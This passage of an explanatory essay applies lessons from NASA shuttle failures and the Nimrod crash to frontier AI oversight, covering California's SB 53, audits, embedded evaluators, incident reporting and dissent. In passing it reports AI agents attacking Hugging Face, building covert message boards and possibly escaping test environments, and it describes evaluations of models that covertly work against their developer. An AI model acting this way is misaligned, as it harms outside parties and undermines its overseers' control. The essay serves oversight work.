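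California made some of these promises compulsory in a 2025 law, SB 53. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a developer of the largest models whose yearly revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

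The law lets companies set their own limits. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, it "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company can therefore loosen a limit, explain why within a month, and comply with the new one. A regulator enforcing such a law could have challenged NASA over the foam, which breached a written requirement for two decades. It would have had a weaker case over the O-rings, because engineers had written a justification for each new level of damage.

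The European Union's Code of Practice requires a company to define tiers for each serious risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. A company whose model reaches the top tier must therefore add another above it. This ensures that there is always a higher warning level, but that level can keep moving up indefinitely as the model advances. The old tier is useful only if reaching it still obliges the company to act.

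OpenAI has written a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover the Californian and European rules, and expects to update it "as our processes and regulatory requirements change". Any working document needs such updates, but a framework that changes whenever the company's processes change will always match what the company already does.

Exceptions can also undermine a fixed limit. More than a third of NASA's waivers for critical parts had gone ten years without a review. Making every exception expire would prompt reviews, but exceptions could still be renewed repeatedly. Lawrence Mulloy waived the booster launch constraint for six flights in a row, one flight at a time. Renewal was easy because the previous shuttle had returned safely. Whoever considers renewing an exception needs to judge it by the original standard, as if nobody had granted it before, and should preferably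 not be the person who granted it last time.

### New evidence for each release

A developer that releases a model in stages gives it first to a small group, watches what happens and then decides whether to widen access. If the release goes ahead unless somebody finds a problem, people who urge caution must prove the danger, as Thiokol's engineers had to. Barkett and colleagues recommend that a model move to the next stage only when there is positive evidence that doing so is safe, and that people independent of those who want to ship it have the power to halt the rollout. They also want separate evidence for each generation of models, so that developers treat earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof".

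The stages also have to be long enough to reveal rare harms. Suppose a model does serious harm in 1 session out of 10,000. A trial of 1,000 sessions has a 90 percent chance of showing no harm, and the developer would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A company under commercial pressure could keep all its stages but make each one too short to detect such harms.

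Barkett and colleagues also recommend the pre-mortem, an exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised. Before a decision, members of a team imagine that the project has already failed and write down why. For an AI release, they would describe the series of decisions that led to the failure. People can then raise doubts without seeming disloyal. The exercise also makes them picture a disaster, which tended to make people more careful in the near-miss experiments of Tinsley and colleagues. But a team that has done many pre-mortems could repeat its earlier answers from memory, and the list does little good unless somebody has to check each item before the release.

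A safety case, a more demanding safeguard, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main attraction is that the developer has to make the argument, so silence or uncertainty counts against going ahead. OpenAI has started writing safety cases for models in training and internal use. Safety cases can still fail, as one did for a British military aircraft.

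On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct, and both the duct and the risk had been there for decades. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence and finished it only the year before. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

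Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, examined the aircraft's loss in the Nimrod Review of 2009. He found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the job was complete. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

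The Nimrod safety case was formally required to show that the aircraft was safe, but nobody had felt a need to prove it. They had tacitly assumed it was safe because of its long record. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand, so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of defending a conclusion.

AI developers face the same temptation when they argue that a new model is probably safe because earlier ones were. One precaution is to write down, before collecting evidence, what findings would defeat the argument. Another is to have a reviewer who, unlike QinetiQ, studies the evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR saw the full text and assessed whether Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions to the public version. In May,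 METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic risk report and said it expected the company to revise the public version. It also listed the differences between its own original and updated reviews. Such a list lets outsiders see which claims changed after someone checked them.

### Auditors inside and outside the company

Overseers can depend on a company for information or money, or come to share its view of what is normal. Internal auditors are best placed to solve the information problem. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that has wide access to the company's records and reports directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. The European Code already requires companies to decide who will assess their management of serious risks and to report the results to the board or a similar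 body.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of a model, of the systems around it, and of the company's decision-making. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways to get past its safeguards. Findings about who can stop a release last longer and cost less to obtain. In late 2025 they saw little evidence that anyone was auditing decision-making at AI companies.

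Internal auditors still work for the company they audit, as NASA's safety staff worked for NASA. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes outside audits with deep access to confidential information, and defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely mostly on what the company gives them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception. In January 2026 the best existing assessments reached only the first level. The paper recommends that the leading developers reach the second level soon, and describes the top two as not yet feasible.

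Brundage and colleagues also say that an audit's findings should lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. This would help with the problem NASA's advisory panel had in 1996, when its approval of a streamlined shuttle programme remained in place after the conditions it had examined changed. Automatic expiry works only if the auditors state their assumptions precisely. If a finding holds "unless the model changes significantly", the company could keep it in force for as long as it wanted.

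SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. Developers must report on any third-party involvement in their risk assessments, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains, but they can choose how much to have.

### Evaluators who work at the company

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models shortly before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI long before that point. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version could not have caught such an incident. METR had already tried examining models earlier. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

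In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access". By mid-October Anthropic had started to give METR this kind of access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish its results. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

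OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November. The table combines the terms that OpenAI and the assessors published with those that Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and training records | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
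| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Samples of model versions, agents' work and monitoring records | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", with few details | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

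These evaluators are serious and ask useful questions, but they do not have employee-like access, as Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where employees talk to each other. This gap is significant because in July the facts about OpenAI's agents were scattered among employees on different teams. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

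The promise itself may be drifting. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that OpenAI linked the programme to the voluntary White House accord it signed in late September and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027. The fair comparison then will be with what Altman promised, because almost any extra access will look like progress if people judge the next phase against this pilot.

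### Who pays, who sees the evidence and who can stop a release

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should be independent of the company they evaluate. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is a poor choice by that standard. Anthropic pays it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

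Philanthropy is one way to reduce evaluators' financial dependence on AI companies. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But donors can lose interest, and an independently funded evaluator still needs a company's permission for access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies. A levy on all large developers, distributed by a public body, would at least prevent a company from choosing the auditor it pays, but it would also expose auditors to political pressure.

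Control over evidence has caused more open conflict. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

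AI companies have reason to worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a competitor. But the details of how a company trains a model are often both commercially valuable and necessary to judge the model's risks. As a partial remedy, OpenAI's assessors can say publicly when a restriction affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know where the gaps are, though not what the missing information was. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

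Employees are another source of evidence. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, colleagues who heard about the dismissals may now say less, and a record of formal access would not show this.

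A government can demand evidence that a reviewer invited by the company cannot. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and ZwillGen notes that the law forbids materially false statements about those risks. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports that the attorney general accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. No court has yet tested these allegations. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* shows that the state sued under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

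The assessors' published terms do not give any of them the power to stop a release. They can publish, and Transluce can take a dispute about its working conditions to the board committee, but OpenAI decides whether to release. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early signs that OpenAI's non-profit foundation is not exercising the oversight it promised state attorneys general, including oversight of when to resume training after an incident. California is seeking an injunction, so a judge could restrict OpenAI's work, but only after the harm that led to the lawsuit.

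Evaluators arguably should not have a veto, because they could be wrong, they answer to no voters, and a company might admit only those who seemed unlikely to use it. A more modest rule would delay a release for a fixed period when an evaluator objects and require the board to answer the objection within that period. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. At NASA, reviewers with the formal power to say no rarely used it, so a veto would not be enough without independent knowledge.

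### Reporting without blame

Civil aviation collects warnings before an accident through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has taken confidential reports from American pilots, controllers and mechanics since 1976. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration, so the reports do not go straight to the agency that can punish people. Staff remove the names and look for patterns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although this does not cover crimes or accidents.

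Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar reporting system for AI. It could have helped with the message boards that OpenAI's agents built in 2026, since several researchers had noticed the behaviour and had broken no rule in doing so. If all developers shared the system, it would also show whether a quirk at one company was appearing at others.

SB 53 creates a narrower reporting channel. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or notify the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Members of the public can also report incidents. But according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts even without an injury if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls and this shows a materially greater risk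 of catastrophe, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

Most near misses therefore fall outside the definition. A California official reading these reports could see no incidents for years even if agents repeatedly escaped their test environments without hurting anyone. A similar record of safe landings reassured NASA. Lowering the reporting threshold could bring in more reports than the office can handle, but its staff could fully investigate a random sample, including some that looked harmless.

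Companies also have internal reporting channels, but these are mostly meant for misconduct. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists "intentional violations" of its AI safety policies, along with breaches of the law, among the things to report. Thiokol's engineers in 1984 would have had no intentional violation to report, only damage that everybody had agreed to accept. OpenAI does ask employees to speak up when they are unsure whether something is misconduct, but they may hesitate to use a form that seems to accuse a colleague.

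Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* explains that Californian law protects covered employees from retaliation when they tell managers, the state attorney general or federal regulators about substantial dangers to public safety. This helps people who already believe a danger is substantial, but normalization of deviance happens earlier, as people come to believe that it isn't.

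### Dissent that needs an answer

Barkett and colleagues propose that companies formally record safety objections, answer them in writing, and pass them to someone outside the chain of managers who want to release the product. This is meant to keep warnings from getting lost, as those of Thiokol's engineers did before Challenger's launch. An executive who overrules a specialist would then have to give a reason that others can examine later.

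NASA's experience in 2006 shows that a recorded objection can reach senior leaders and still be overruled, which does not necessarily mean the procedure failed. The procedure fails when the answers become standard phrases. "Management has considered this risk and accepts it" could answer any objection. A useful answer would state which fact or assumption the executive disputes and what result would prove the objector right. The board could then compare a year's objections with what happened. It would also need to track the number of objections, because a fall to zero might mean either that the models were safer or that people had given up objecting.

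Safeguards also need to address silence, like that of Thiokol's engineers at the end of the teleconference before the Challenger launch. A company could ask each specialist for a written view before the meeting, when nobody yet knows what the most senior person thinks.

### Changing a limit that was wrong

One objection to safeguards that freeze early limits is that they make oversight worse, because people set the first limits on a new technology when they know least about it. The shuttle's designers partly guessed how much debris the orbiter would meet. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote early thresholds for AI that can copy itself and later decided that these were premature. Overly strict limits also do harm by getting people used to making exceptions. NASA granted thousands of waivers, and reviewers eventually learned very little from them. If critics call every revision drift, companies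 may also write limits so vague that they never need revising.

Adopting a better way of measuring danger is different from becoming more willing to accept it. To keep the two separate, a company can adopt the better measure immediately and continue to apply the old criterion for a fixed time. If both allow a release, it goes ahead. If they disagree, somebody has to explain why before the company can retire the old criterion.

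For example, if NASA had kept counting cracked shuttle turbine blades as well as broken ones for a few years, reviewers would have seen 17 failures when cracks counted and none when only breaks did, on the same two turbines. They might still have chosen the looser definition, but they would have seen how much the failure count depended on it.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a more recent example. The company clarified that the threshold referred to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, which had risen much more. This may well be the better measure. But if Anthropic had published results under both readings for the next few models, outsiders could have seen that the choice between them determined whether the threshold had been far exceeded or not quite reached.

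Running an old test alongside a new one fails when the old test no longer distinguishes between models, as happened with Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge. If the company ran those tests alongside new ones, it would have to hold back every model or admit that it was releasing them without the assurance it used to require. That admission would be valuable, but running both tests would not have helped produce it.

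Agreement between the old and new criteria on a few releases is also weak evidence that they match. If they agree on five models in a row, they could still disagree about 45 percent of the time, by the same calculation that gave 12 percent for the shuttle's 24 safe flights. Agreement on obviously harmless models is even weaker evidence. Developers could compare the criteria better by applying both to older models and to versions without safeguards, since these include cases that a good criterion should reject.

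This safeguard would also be expensive. If NASA had needed to satisfy every original prediction as well as every revised one, the shuttle would rarely have flown. Companies could make the safeguard binding only for limits on severe or irreversible harm, and just report both results for the rest. That would save money but give less protection, because a result that blocks nothing is easy to ignore.

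When a criterion is replaced more than once, reviewers should compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor, using the same test cases. This is because a third criterion might agree closely with the second, and the second with the first, while the third allows much more than the first did. A company that has learned that the original limit was too strict can still relax it, but it would have to argue for that change separately and say how much more risk it is asking people to accept.
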